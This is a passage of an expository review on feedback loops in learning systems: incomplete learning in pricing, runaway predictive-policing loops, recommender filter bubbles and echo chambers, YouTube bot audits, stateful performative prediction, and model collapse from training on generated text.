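Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison in which a greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Slivkins and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed, since some settings confirm the need to explore. A hospital cannot easily tell in advance whether it needs to explore, because that depends on the effects it is trying to learn.

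### Prices and controls that confirm a wrong estimate

A shop that can charge any price can still get stuck at the wrong one, even though sales at one price give some information about sales at others. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 5p units a day at a price of p dollars. The best price is $10, which brings in $500 a day. After a few unusual days, the shop wrongly estimates its daily sales as 150 − 15p, so the best price appears to be $5.

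At $5 the estimate predicts 75 sales a day, and the shop does sell 75 a day on average, because 100 − 25 = 75. It earns $375 a day instead of $500. Its estimate of how strongly customers react to price is three times the true value, but the shop cannot detect this from sales at a single price.

den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best may never learn the optimal one. Economists and control engineers call this incomplete learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, describe how estimates can settle at an uninformative fixed point, where the chosen action would give the same results whatever the true value was. They also trace the term to the economist Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that incomplete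 learning can happen even to a learner with the best possible strategy, if it values present rewards more than future ones. At some point, another experiment may not be worth its cost. Exploration collapse can therefore be a reasonable choice for the learner, even if later users would have preferred more experiments.

Keskin and Zeevi found that small variations in a learner's own actions dislodge it from such a point, but fluctuations in the unknown quantity need not. Changes in that quantity help only if they move its true value away from the uninformative point fast enough. Keskin and Zeevi also proved that a learner can avoid incomplete learning without deliberate experiments if it estimates from a limited window of recent data and adjusts that window suitably. Similarly, Denrell and March found that a poor memory weakens the hot stove effect.

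Den Boer and Zwart instead require prices to vary. Their seller charges the price that looks best unless it falls inside a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices, in which case the seller moves to the edge of the interval. In the example, if the shop had to charge $5.50, it would expect 67.5 sales a day but average 72.5, and the difference would begin to show that its estimated slope was wrong. The interval narrows as data accumulate, so the experiments become cheaper. Over T periods, total lost revenue grows only slightly faster than √T, which is close to the best rate any method can achieve in several versions of the problem.

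A learner can also fail to discover that an action has any effect. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) considers a system with two controls, each penalized when used. If the operator initially estimates that the second control has no effect, the best plan under that estimate never uses it. The data then contain no information about the second control's effect, so the estimate stays at zero.

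Control engineers call their version of coverage persistency of excitation. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) explains that the inputs must excite every mode of a system's behaviour before engineers can identify the system from the data. Szpruch and colleagues achieve this by setting aside some episodes for exploration. When only these episodes provide useful data, total losses over N episodes grow roughly as √N under favourable assumptions. If normal operation also provides useful data, losses grow only as the square of log N.

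### Counting more where one looks more

The learners above divide an option's total results by the number of trials, so fewer trials make an estimate less certain but do not automatically lower it. A police department makes a different mistake when it compares raw numbers of recorded crimes without dividing by the time officers spent in each area. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, and a model trained on these records will send them back there.

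*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The share of each colour is the police department's estimate of that area's share of crime. The department aims to divide patrols in proportion to crime. Each day it draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The chance of finding a crime on a visit is the area's crime rate, so the officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas.

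If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points. Over many repetitions, the average final share equals the starting share, so on average the loop preserves the initial error without enlarging it. For example, a department that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will, on average, send 60% of its patrols to A in the long run, although the areas are identical.

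If the crime rates differ even slightly, the error grows. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn is evenly split, 0.11/0.21 = 52.4% of new balls are black. This would be the right share of patrols for B, but adding these balls raises B's share of the urn, so the officer visits B more often. At every split, black balls make up a larger share of the balls added than of the balls already in the urn. Ensign and colleagues show that B's share eventually reaches 100%, whatever the starting numbers.

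Reaching this limit can take a very long time. With ten balls of each colour at the start, and leaving chance aside, the same rule implies that B's share would take about 37 years of daily patrols to reach 60%, and that the officer would have to record more than 300 billion crimes before it reached 90%. When crime rates are this close, early luck matters far more over any realistic period than the runaway does. The runaway is much faster when the rates differ more.

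Police also learn of crimes from residents, and these reports can arrive from an area that no officer visited. Ensign and colleagues call them reported incidents, as opposed to the discovered incidents that officers find on patrol. If the department gives the two kinds equal weight and residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, their formula gives these results:

| Crime rates in A and B | Data | Long-run share of patrols in B | Share in proportion to crime |
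|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | Discovered only | Random | 50% |
| 10%, 11% | Discovered only | 100% | 52.4% |
| 10%, 10% | Discovered and reported | 50% | 50% |
| 10%, 11% | Discovered and reported | 53.6% | 52.4% |

The reports reduce the bias and make the final split independent of the starting numbers, so early luck no longer has a lasting effect. But this relies on accurate reporting, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

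### The Oakland simulation and its correction

The team tested the urn with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They took the starting balls from police records and the crime rates from estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. One comparison paired the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Another paired the top area with a randomly chosen one that had seven. The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but its estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high (3.69 incidents against 2.36).

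Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the top area in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. When the urn used only discovered incidents, that area's share moved towards 100% in both. When accurate reports get equal weight, the formula gives about 60% and 66%. In these simulations, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate a system that forgets old records, but the team found similar results without this.

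"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" simulated PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. The program trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulated department chose between two areas at random, in proportion to their predicted crime rates. Over 300 runs of a year each, the areas' patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle in proportion to their true crime rates. These experiments show how the program responds to data it helped generate, but nobody measured a runaway loop in a real police force.

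One correction for biased patrol data discards a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled areas. In this model, each area has its own colour of ball in an urn, and the department draws a ball to decide where to send an officer. If the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one for the patrolled area only if the second ball has the other colour. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in area A and 100 in area B, and has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any day in either area. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps about a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves about nine from each.

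This filter makes the urn's long-run shares match the true crime rates. When the team filtered PredPol's training data in the same way, the program's predictions also fluctuated around the correct values, though they remained noisy. The filter works without changing the program, so a department could use it with software it cannot inspect.

A department can weight its records instead of discarding some of them. It counts each discovered crime as 1 divided by the probability that an officer would be in that area. The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published this method in 1952. In the example, 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both give 100, the number of crimes the officer would have found by spending all 1,000 days in either area.

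Both versions correct only for how often officers visit. If officers record more offences per visit in one area because they search people there more aggressively, the weighted figures will still exaggerate its crime rate.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to maintain coverage is to make some choices at random. A common rule, called epsilon-greedy, chooses at random in a fixed share of cases (epsilon, which is unrelated to sensitivity here) and greedily in the rest. In the 60/50 example, a learner that chooses at random in 10% of cases and has correctly settled on A will still use B in 5% of them. It loses about five successes per 1,000 cases, while the purely greedy learner loses at least 29 on average. The loss continues after the answer is clear, unless the learner gradually reduces the share of random choices.

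Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration also burdens the current user, mainly for the benefit of later users, which may be unfair. Bastani and colleagues add that it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment other than the one that looks best, and that an unsuitable advertisement can drive a customer away permanently.

"Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits" proposes an algorithm called Greedy-First, which begins by choosing whichever option looks best so far and runs a statistical test on the data it collects. It starts to explore only if the test indicates that some option is not receiving varied enough cases. A hospital could also abandon the option at that point, but it would at least know that the evidence was thin. In the paper's simulations, Greedy-First did better than standard exploring algorithms even when patients were not diverse enough for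 a purely greedy algorithm.

A more targeted approach, called optimism, adds a bonus to each option's average that shrinks as the option is tried more. Suppose the bonus is √(2/n) after n trials and scores are capped at 1. After the unlucky start in which A failed and B succeeded, both options score 1. Once B has had about ten trials and its average is near 0.5, its score drops below A's and the learner returns to A.

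A bonus of fixed size makes permanent failure rarer but does not rule it out, because a longer run of bad luck can still push A's score below B's for good. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the bonus must grow slowly with the total number of cases to prevent this. The standard algorithm UCB1 uses such a bonus, and its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Banihashem and colleagues also found that if a small fraction of customers are optimistic about little-known products, their reviews can help everyone else. Pessimism fails about as often as greedy choice. A bank that refuses applicants because their credit files are thin is pessimistic in this sense.

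Optimism directs trials to the options with the least evidence, which may suit an online shop better than a hospital. It is also hard to impose when users make their own choices. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) asked whether users might explore enough for their own benefit, for example by making several attempts at a task with an AI system and keeping the best result. If two options always gave the same payoff and each user kept the better of two attempts, the first user would try both and show everyone which was better. But in their model, where payoffs vary and each attempt carries a small penalty, users can permanently give up on the better option, whatever fixed number of attempts each one makes. A platform therefore needs some exploration that does not depend on users' own interests.

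Reweighting doesn't require anyone to accept a worse option or an unnecessary patrol, but it makes estimates less precise. If an officer visits area B on 1% of days, each crime found there gets a weight of 100. In 1,000 days the officer makes about ten visits. If the chance of finding a crime on each visit is 10%, there is a 35% chance of finding none in ten visits, which would make the area look free of crime.

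If the officer never goes to B, weighting can't correct the estimate, because there are no records from B to multiply. The filter also fails, because it discards every record from A and has none from B, so the estimate doesn't change. This limitation matters in practice because PredPol normally sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions, whereas the simulated department chose areas at random and always had some chance of visiting both.

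Random trials and optimism can restart learning about an option with no data because both lead the learner to try it. A learner that cannot try the option needs information from outside the loop. A police department can use residents' reports, a shop may know something about how demand depends on price, and a bank can assume a range of repayment probabilities for the applicants it rejects, as Valdrighi and colleagues propose. This information can be wrong. If residents of one area seldom call the police, for example, the department will not find out what their reports miss until it sends someone there.

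## Recommender systems and users whose interests change

Suppose a video platform finds that a user clicks on 40% of the cooking videos it shows her and 30% of the history videos, so it starts to fill her page with cooking videos. A year later it shows her history videos again. If she still clicks on 30% of them, her interests have stayed the same and only the platform's model of them had narrowed. If she clicks on 10%, a year of cooking videos may have changed what she likes.

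People often confuse these two loops because both fill the page with cooking. In the first, the platform behaves like the greedy learner of the previous section, and a few random trials would correct its low estimate of the user's interest in history. In the second, that estimate is now accurate, so trials would only confirm it.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two loops, the filter bubble and the echo chamber. A filter bubble is the limited selection that a recommender serves to a user. An echo chamber is the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, which can rise or fall. Either can occur alone. A user with fixed tastes can be in a filter bubble, and in some models a user's interests become extreme even if the recommender chooses everything at random.

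### Users with fixed interests

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the first loop by simulating 100 users whose preferences never changed. Their paper, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for what happens when a platform trains on choices that its own recommendations influenced and treats those choices as evidence of preference.

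Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user chose one. Users estimated nearly correctly how much they would enjoy an item, but they also favoured items near the top of the page. They would choose the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if it looked about six times as valuable. The recommender then counted the choice as evidence that the user liked similar items, whether the user had chosen the item for its value or its position.

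The team compared four common types of recommender with one that chose at random and an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each user. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after 10 rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users became, the team paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. Each pair's score was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. For example, two users who have each chosen ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should enjoy similar things, so the team subtracted the score that the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

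When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without a matching rise in users' utility (the value they got from their choices). The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had become most like their partner's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that users with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model with few parameters describes them badly.

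The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of retraining, because users in the second version also received trained recommendations for 90 rounds instead of 50. But the pattern does not seem to depend on the original code. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a tool for simulating recommenders, rebuilt the experiment from its published description and ran each recommender 400 times, compared with ten in the original study. Similarity again increased much more with repeated training.

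Confounded data also distort the tests that developers use to choose between recommenders. A developer usually hides some past choices from the algorithms and checks which one predicts them best. Chaney and colleagues point out that this test favours algorithms resembling the one that was running when users made those choices. In a preliminary trial, they found that giving the recorded choices different weights could both raise utility and reduce similarity, much as reweighting corrects patrol data.

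In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) found that the range of films narrowed in a simulation based on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They measured how much the films in a set differed by comparing tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". The average difference fell from 6.75 before the simulated recommendations began to 6.30 after ten rounds. The team also tried several search methods to find ratings that would get one user more varied recommendations, but none worked.

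Despite the title, this is a filter bubble in Jiang and colleagues' terms, and the set-up makes narrowing hard to avoid. Simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave it the exact rating the model had predicted, whereas a real user who disliked yet another war film would give it a low rating. Each round added 100 films to a user's record, so by the tenth round the model was training on 1,000 of its own predictions per user and had received no new information about what users liked.

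### Performative prediction with state

A theory of the second loop has to account for a habit that builds up over a year. The basic framework of performative prediction leaves out state, meaning what a user or population carries over from earlier deployments. With state, the same model can produce different data at different times.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add state by replacing the distribution map D(θ) with a transition map. If d is the current distribution of data and the developer deploys θ, the next distribution is

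d′ = Tr(d; θ)

If the developer kept using the same model, the data might settle at a distribution that the model no longer changes. Brown and colleagues call a model and a distribution a stable pair if the model leaves the distribution unchanged and retraining on that distribution produces the same model.

The sensitivity ε now limits two influences. If two populations start with different data and receive different models, the distance between their next distributions is at most ε times the distance between their old ones plus ε times the distance between the models. With a γ-strongly convex and β-smooth loss, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

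ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

For squared loss, where β and γ are equal, this means ε must be below ½, rather than below 1 as in the case without state.

Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter limit is necessary. In a version of it about music, a service predicts how many hours a week its users will listen to a genre, and features the genre more when the prediction is higher. The actual hours equal 1 plus ε times last week's hours plus ε times the prediction. The table compares this rule with one that leaves out last week's hours.

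| Rule | Successive predictions | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No habit, ε = 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 | 2.5 |
| Habit, ε = 0.4 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 | 5 |
| Habit, ε = 0.6 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | none |

At ε = 0.6, raising the prediction by one hour adds 0.6 hours of listening in the first week. The extra listening strengthens the habit, so if the service kept the higher prediction, the increase would grow to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 hours. Because this long-run effect is larger than the change in the prediction, retraining diverges. The long-run effect per hour of prediction is ε/(1 − ε), which reaches 1 at ε = ½. A developer who measured the effect for only one week would find 0.6, which is below 1, and wrongly conclude that retraining would converge.

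The condition can also be too strict, because it uses one number, ε, for both the population's dependence on its past data and the influence of the model. Brown and colleagues describe a population that moves a fixed fraction of the way each round towards the data that the current model would eventually produce. If the fraction is 10%, the population carries over 90% of its old data, so ε is at least 0.9 and the theorem guarantees nothing for squared loss. Yet retraining still converges, though more slowly, if the feedback strength b is below 1. At b = 0.5, each round removes 5% of the remaining distance to the stable point, compared with 50% if people reacted at once.

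They also considered groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, and proved that retraining then converges under the ordinary condition ε < γ/β. They tested this on the credit data from the earlier simulations, with one group responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest. If the bank waited for all three groups to catch up before retraining, it retrained fewer times at moderate sensitivities, but convergence always took more rounds.

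State also changes what it means for a model to be optimal. Brown and colleagues judge each model by its loss after the data have stopped changing in response to it, and prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) apart. The factor 1/(1 − ε) is new, but it stays below 2 whenever their theorem guarantees convergence. In principle, a developer could search for the best model with reinforcement learning, which learns by trying actions and observing rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that more specialised methods can be more efficient, because the data from each deployment provide information about many other models.

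Farina and Perdomo extended their result on no-regret learners to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. Such a learner produces a sequence of models that is stable on average, even if users' interests never settle. But this kind of stability doesn't account for what users would have come to like under a different recommender. A music service that gradually turned all its listeners into fans of one genre would count as stable if it predicted that change correctly.

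### Interests that reinforce themselves

Jiang and colleagues asked when a user's interest runs to an extreme. They represented the user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit. The probability of a click is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. Each time the recommender shows the item, the interest rises by a fixed amount, called the drift, if the user clicks, and falls by the same amount if the user doesn't.

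Suppose the drift is 0.01 and the interest starts at 1. The user is more likely to click than not, so the interest tends to rise, which makes clicks even more likely. Ignoring chance, the interest reaches 3 after about 280 showings. If it starts at −1, it falls to −3 in the same time, and the probability of a click drops from 27% to 5%. Two users who start just above and just below 0 can therefore end up at opposite extremes.

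Jiang and colleagues call interests weakly degenerate if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if they later return, and strongly degenerate if the distance grows to infinity. Interests are weakly degenerate whenever an interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising and one below it always has a chance of falling. Even an interest that normally returns to its usual level is weakly degenerate under this condition, because in unlimited time random changes will occasionally carry it past any limit. Strong degeneracy requires that the size of each step be limited and that, on average, a high interest keep rising and a low one keep falling.

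The team then simulated one user and 100 items, with starting interests between −1 and 1. The recommender showed five items per step for 5,000 steps, and the team repeated the simulation 30 times for each of five algorithms:

- The Optimal Oracle was given the drift of every item and showed the five with the highest.
- The Oracle was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five strongest.
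- Thompson sampling showed items at random, favouring those that its data suggested were most likely to get clicks.
- UCB added a bonus to items it had seldom shown, like the optimistic methods of the previous section.
- The random recommender ignored the user's reactions.

The user's interests changed fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under every algorithm except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

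The drifts in the simulation were random values between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half were negative. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, interest diverges only when the drift is positive, although they state that it diverges for every item. When the drift is negative, clicking lowers the interest and not clicking raises it, which pulls the interest back towards zero.

### Why accuracy and exploration can make it worse

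The Oracle had perfect information about current interests, and it changed them faster than the two algorithms that had to learn them from clicks. It went straight to the items the user already liked. These were the most likely to get clicks, the clicks strengthened the interest, and the Oracle then had even more reason to show the same items. Thompson sampling and UCB spent some of their recommendations on other items while they were still learning. The Optimal Oracle was faster still because it selected directly for change, although it also showed items that the user came to dislike. (A later section deals with recommenders rewarded for changing preferences.)

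The ranking depends partly on how the team measured change. They took the square root of the sum of squared changes, which gives one large change more weight than many small ones. If every item had the same drift, showing the same five items at every step would produce a distance about 4.5 times as large as spreading the recommendations evenly over 100 items, even though the simple sum of the changes would be equal. The measure is reasonable for studying extremes, but it does not show that the more accurate recommender changed the user more in total.

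Adding a little randomness to the Oracle made interests degenerate faster. Without randomness, the Oracle tends to stay with the items the user liked best at the start, some of which may have a small drift. Random variation occasionally brings in an item with a larger drift. Interest in that item grows quickly, so it rises to the top and the Oracle shows it regularly. Further randomness spread the recommendations over more items, and degeneration slowed again. Exploration corrects a recommender's mistakes about fixed interests, but here it also helps the recommender find the items that reinforce themselves most strongly.

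A larger pool of items slowed the learning algorithms. With 10,000 items and five recommendations per step, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show each item once, so few items are shown often enough to become extreme. But the larger pool sped up both oracles, because it contains items with higher drifts or stronger initial interest.

A fixed pool only postpones the problem. After 1,000 steps, the recommender has filled 5,000 slots, so it needs at least 500 items to avoid showing any item more than ten times. By step 10,000, it needs at least 5,000 items. The pool must therefore grow at least in proportion to time, or the number of showings per item will eventually exceed any limit.

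The team tested this over 10,000 steps with a pool that grew to about 600 items and another that grew by five items per step. Under random choice and UCB, interests almost stopped moving in both pools, although the counting argument implies that the slower-growing pool would not keep them stable in a longer run. Under Thompson sampling, they almost stopped moving only in the faster-growing pool. Both oracles drove interests to extremes in both pools, because new items make no difference if the recommender keeps showing the old favourites.

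Real video platforms may not meet this condition even though they receive new videos all the time, because Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, such as cooking or news. If watching one political video strengthens a taste for politics in general, each new political video continues the same process instead of starting a new one, and the number of categories grows much more slowly than the number of videos.

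### Interests that return or level off

These results assume that interests reinforce themselves. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule in which the next interest equals (1 + k) times the current one plus a constant c. Suppose c keeps an interest of 2 at 2. If k is −0.1, any deviation from 2 shrinks by 10% with each showing, so a user whose interest starts at 5 loses about half of the excess in seven showings. A negative k might describe someone who tires of cooking videos after seeing too many. If k is 0.1, deviations grow by 10% with each showing, so even a user who starts at 2.1 keeps moving further from 2.

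When k is between −2 and 0, the interest returns to its balance point no matter how often the recommender shows the item. The rule is then a contraction, like the retraining that converges under weak feedback. The recommender could still fail to learn about the user's other interests, which would put the user in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber.

Interests can also level off at a point that depends on the recommendations, as in the population that moves 10% of the way each round. If the starting user's taste for cooking followed such a rule, a year of cooking videos would raise it to some limit, and it would decline again after the platform varied its recommendations. A bounded scale doesn't rule out degeneracy, because Jiang and colleagues also count an interest as degenerate if it runs to the edge of the scale. An interest avoids degeneracy if the pull towards the extreme weakens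 before the interest gets there.

The choice between these models matters more than the choice of algorithm, and clicks alone are not enough to tell which model is right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot observe interests directly and need a proxy for them. They cite an analysis of real MovieLens data in which both the recommended films and the films users engaged with became less varied over time. That pattern fits either loop, but it would also occur if people became more certain of their tastes.

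### Bots on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the influence of recommendations from that of users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, they selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from centrist users and 93 from users with far-right viewing habits. They deliberately over-represented the far-right histories because these made up only 1.12% of the records.

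For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar, and the third chose at random from the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

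On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The gap was small for centrist users and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half of the history. In the team's statistical model, each such video widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points on a partisanship score where 0 is the centre, so forty would add about 0.1. The gap did not change appreciably over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations became steadily more extreme.

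In a second experiment, bots that had watched far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the bots had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The sidebar therefore seems to adapt quickly when a user's behaviour changes. Far-right recommendations lasted longer on the homepage, and longest after the 120-video history.

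In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested YouTube with 100,000 automated accounts. YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's political leaning, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as they followed more recommendations. A growing proportion of recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, although the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology.

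The two studies make different comparisons, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Haroon and colleagues examined how recommendations vary with a viewer's leaning and with the length of the recommendation trail. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what a particular person watched next. A recommendation to a heavy viewer of far-right channels can lean right and still be more moderate than what that person watches next.

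Bots have no interests to change, so these studies can detect a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also treat the gap between the real person's next 60 videos and the bots' as the person's own preference. This is an imperfect measure of independent preference because the person may have spent years on YouTube before the study began, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their taste for partisan videos.

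### What exploration is worth on a live platform

Platforms can measure some effects of exploration with an ordinary A/B test, in which they randomly divide users into two groups, give one group a changed recommender and compare the groups' behaviour. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) explains that this captures effects on users but misses effects on the catalogue. If the treatment group discovers a good new video, the ordinary recommender learns about it too and can show it to the control group. The control group then shares the benefit, while the treatment group sits through the exploratory recommendations that fail.

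The solution is to divide the catalogue as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might explore a separate 5% of the videos, so that each video gets as much exploration as it would if the whole platform adopted the change. The platform then counts how many videos attract more than a set number of positive reactions after exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* uses seven days to measure short-term growth and three months to measure long-term growth.

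*Online Matching* (2023) reports a test of this kind on a pool of roughly ten million recently uploaded videos. The platform split the pool into ten parts and used 6% of user traffic to explore one of them. The number of videos that found an audience grew, while overall user engagement fell by 0.05%. Because 6% of the traffic was exploring 10% of the videos, each video got less exploration than it would in a full launch, so the test may have understated the gain.

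This is good evidence that a large platform can explore with little loss. But it only covers what the platform learns about its videos, and a recommender could find thousands of new videos while showing each user an ever narrower range of subjects. To find out whether exploration keeps users' interests from narrowing, an experimenter would have to follow the same users long enough to see their interests change.

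### Why short experiments cannot settle the question

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports naturalistic experiments on YouTube that tested people instead of bots. A brief period of slanted recommendations did little to polarize them. This is evidence against an echo chamber that shifts people's political views within a few sessions, but much weaker evidence against one that acts slowly.

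The stateful models show how much a recommender's effect after a week can differ from its eventual effect. Suppose that new recommendations eventually shift an attitude, and that each day people move 1% of the remaining way. After a week, they have made only 7% of the eventual change. If researchers can detect shifts of two points or more on a 100-point scale and detect no shift after a week, the eventual shift could still be as large as 29 points. But if people move half of the remaining way each day, more than 99% of the change happens within the week, and the same null result rules out any eventual shift much above two points. Researchers cannot tell which rate is correct unless they run the experiment long enough to see the change level off.

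Early measurements are even less informative for interests that reinforce themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' model, an interest that starts at 0.1 with a drift of 0.01 takes about 140 showings to reach 0.2. The probability of a click rises from 52.5% to 55%, a change that a small study would probably miss. After another 1,000 showings, the probability is above 99%.

Observational studies can follow users for longer than experiments can, but they lack the comparison that makes experiments convincing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real YouTube users for many months. On average, these users did not watch more radical videos over time, and how much they watched was closely related to what they read and watched elsewhere. This counts against a strong general drift towards extremes. But the studies recorded what people watched, not what YouTube recommended, so they cannot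 show what the same people would have watched if the recommendations had been different. An average can also hide a minority whose interest in radical videos kept growing, along with others whose interest faded.

Even a year-long A/B test might not reproduce the loop. If 1% of users receive altered recommendations and the platform trains one model on everyone's data, the model barely responds to changes in those users because most of its data comes from the other 99%. The test therefore measures how people react to different recommendations but misses most of the effect those reactions have on the next model. To capture that effect, the platform would need to train a separate model for each group only on that group's data, as the catalogue experiments do with videos, and keep the groups apart for as long as interests take to change.

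## Generative models trained on their own output

Generative models, which produce text or images, can directly supply data for later training, whereas recommenders influence their training data through users' choices. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by training on large collections of text, often gathered from the web. When people publish text that a model generated and developers gather text from the web again, the next model trains partly on the output of the last one.

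In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov et al. (2024) argue that training generative models on their own output leads to model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output varies much less than the original data and hardly resembles it.

### How rare items disappear

Suppose a model only has to produce the names of birds. It trains on 100 records, one of which is "hoopoe", and it learns all the frequencies exactly. The next model trains on 100 names drawn at random from the first model's output. The chance that none of them is "hoopoe" is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, the second model gives "hoopoe" a probability of zero, and no later model can produce the name. If the third model is trained the same way on the second model's output, the chance that the name has disappeared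 by then is 53%.

Shumailov and colleagues show that such a process eventually leaves only one name, because a name that disappears can't return. Each name's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so "hoopoe", which started at 1%, has a 99% chance of disappearing.

More data slows the process. The chance of drawing two different names from the model falls, on average, by a fraction 1/n per generation, where n is the number of records. With 100 records it halves in about 69 generations, and with a million it takes about 693,000. A larger dataset makes names that would be rare in a small one less likely to disappear, but a name that appears only once in a million records still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

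The same thing happens to measurements that follow a bell curve. If each generation fits a new curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates this case and a two-outcome version of the bird example, with 100 samples per generation.

With infinite data, exactly 1% of the generated names would be hoopoes, and the second model would be identical to the first. Every possible model is performatively stable in this case, so the loop would also preserve any error in the first model. If that model wrongly gave hoopoes a probability of 2%, every later model would do the same.

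### The experiment behind the collapse claim

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the original text and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on this dataset, starting again from a pre-trained model. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the experiment five times.

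They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations used no original text, the paper reports "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or from 20 to 28, but either way it stayed well below the initial 115.

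The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with muddled architectural history, while generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations lost variety, producing more text to which the original model assigned a high probability. They also added errors of their own, producing more text that the original model would almost never have produced.

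In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These models made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

The method of generating text probably contributed to the collapse, along with finite sampling, which was the cause in the bird example. The team used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search favours common phrases even when the model has learned the rare ones correctly.

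### Keeping the real data

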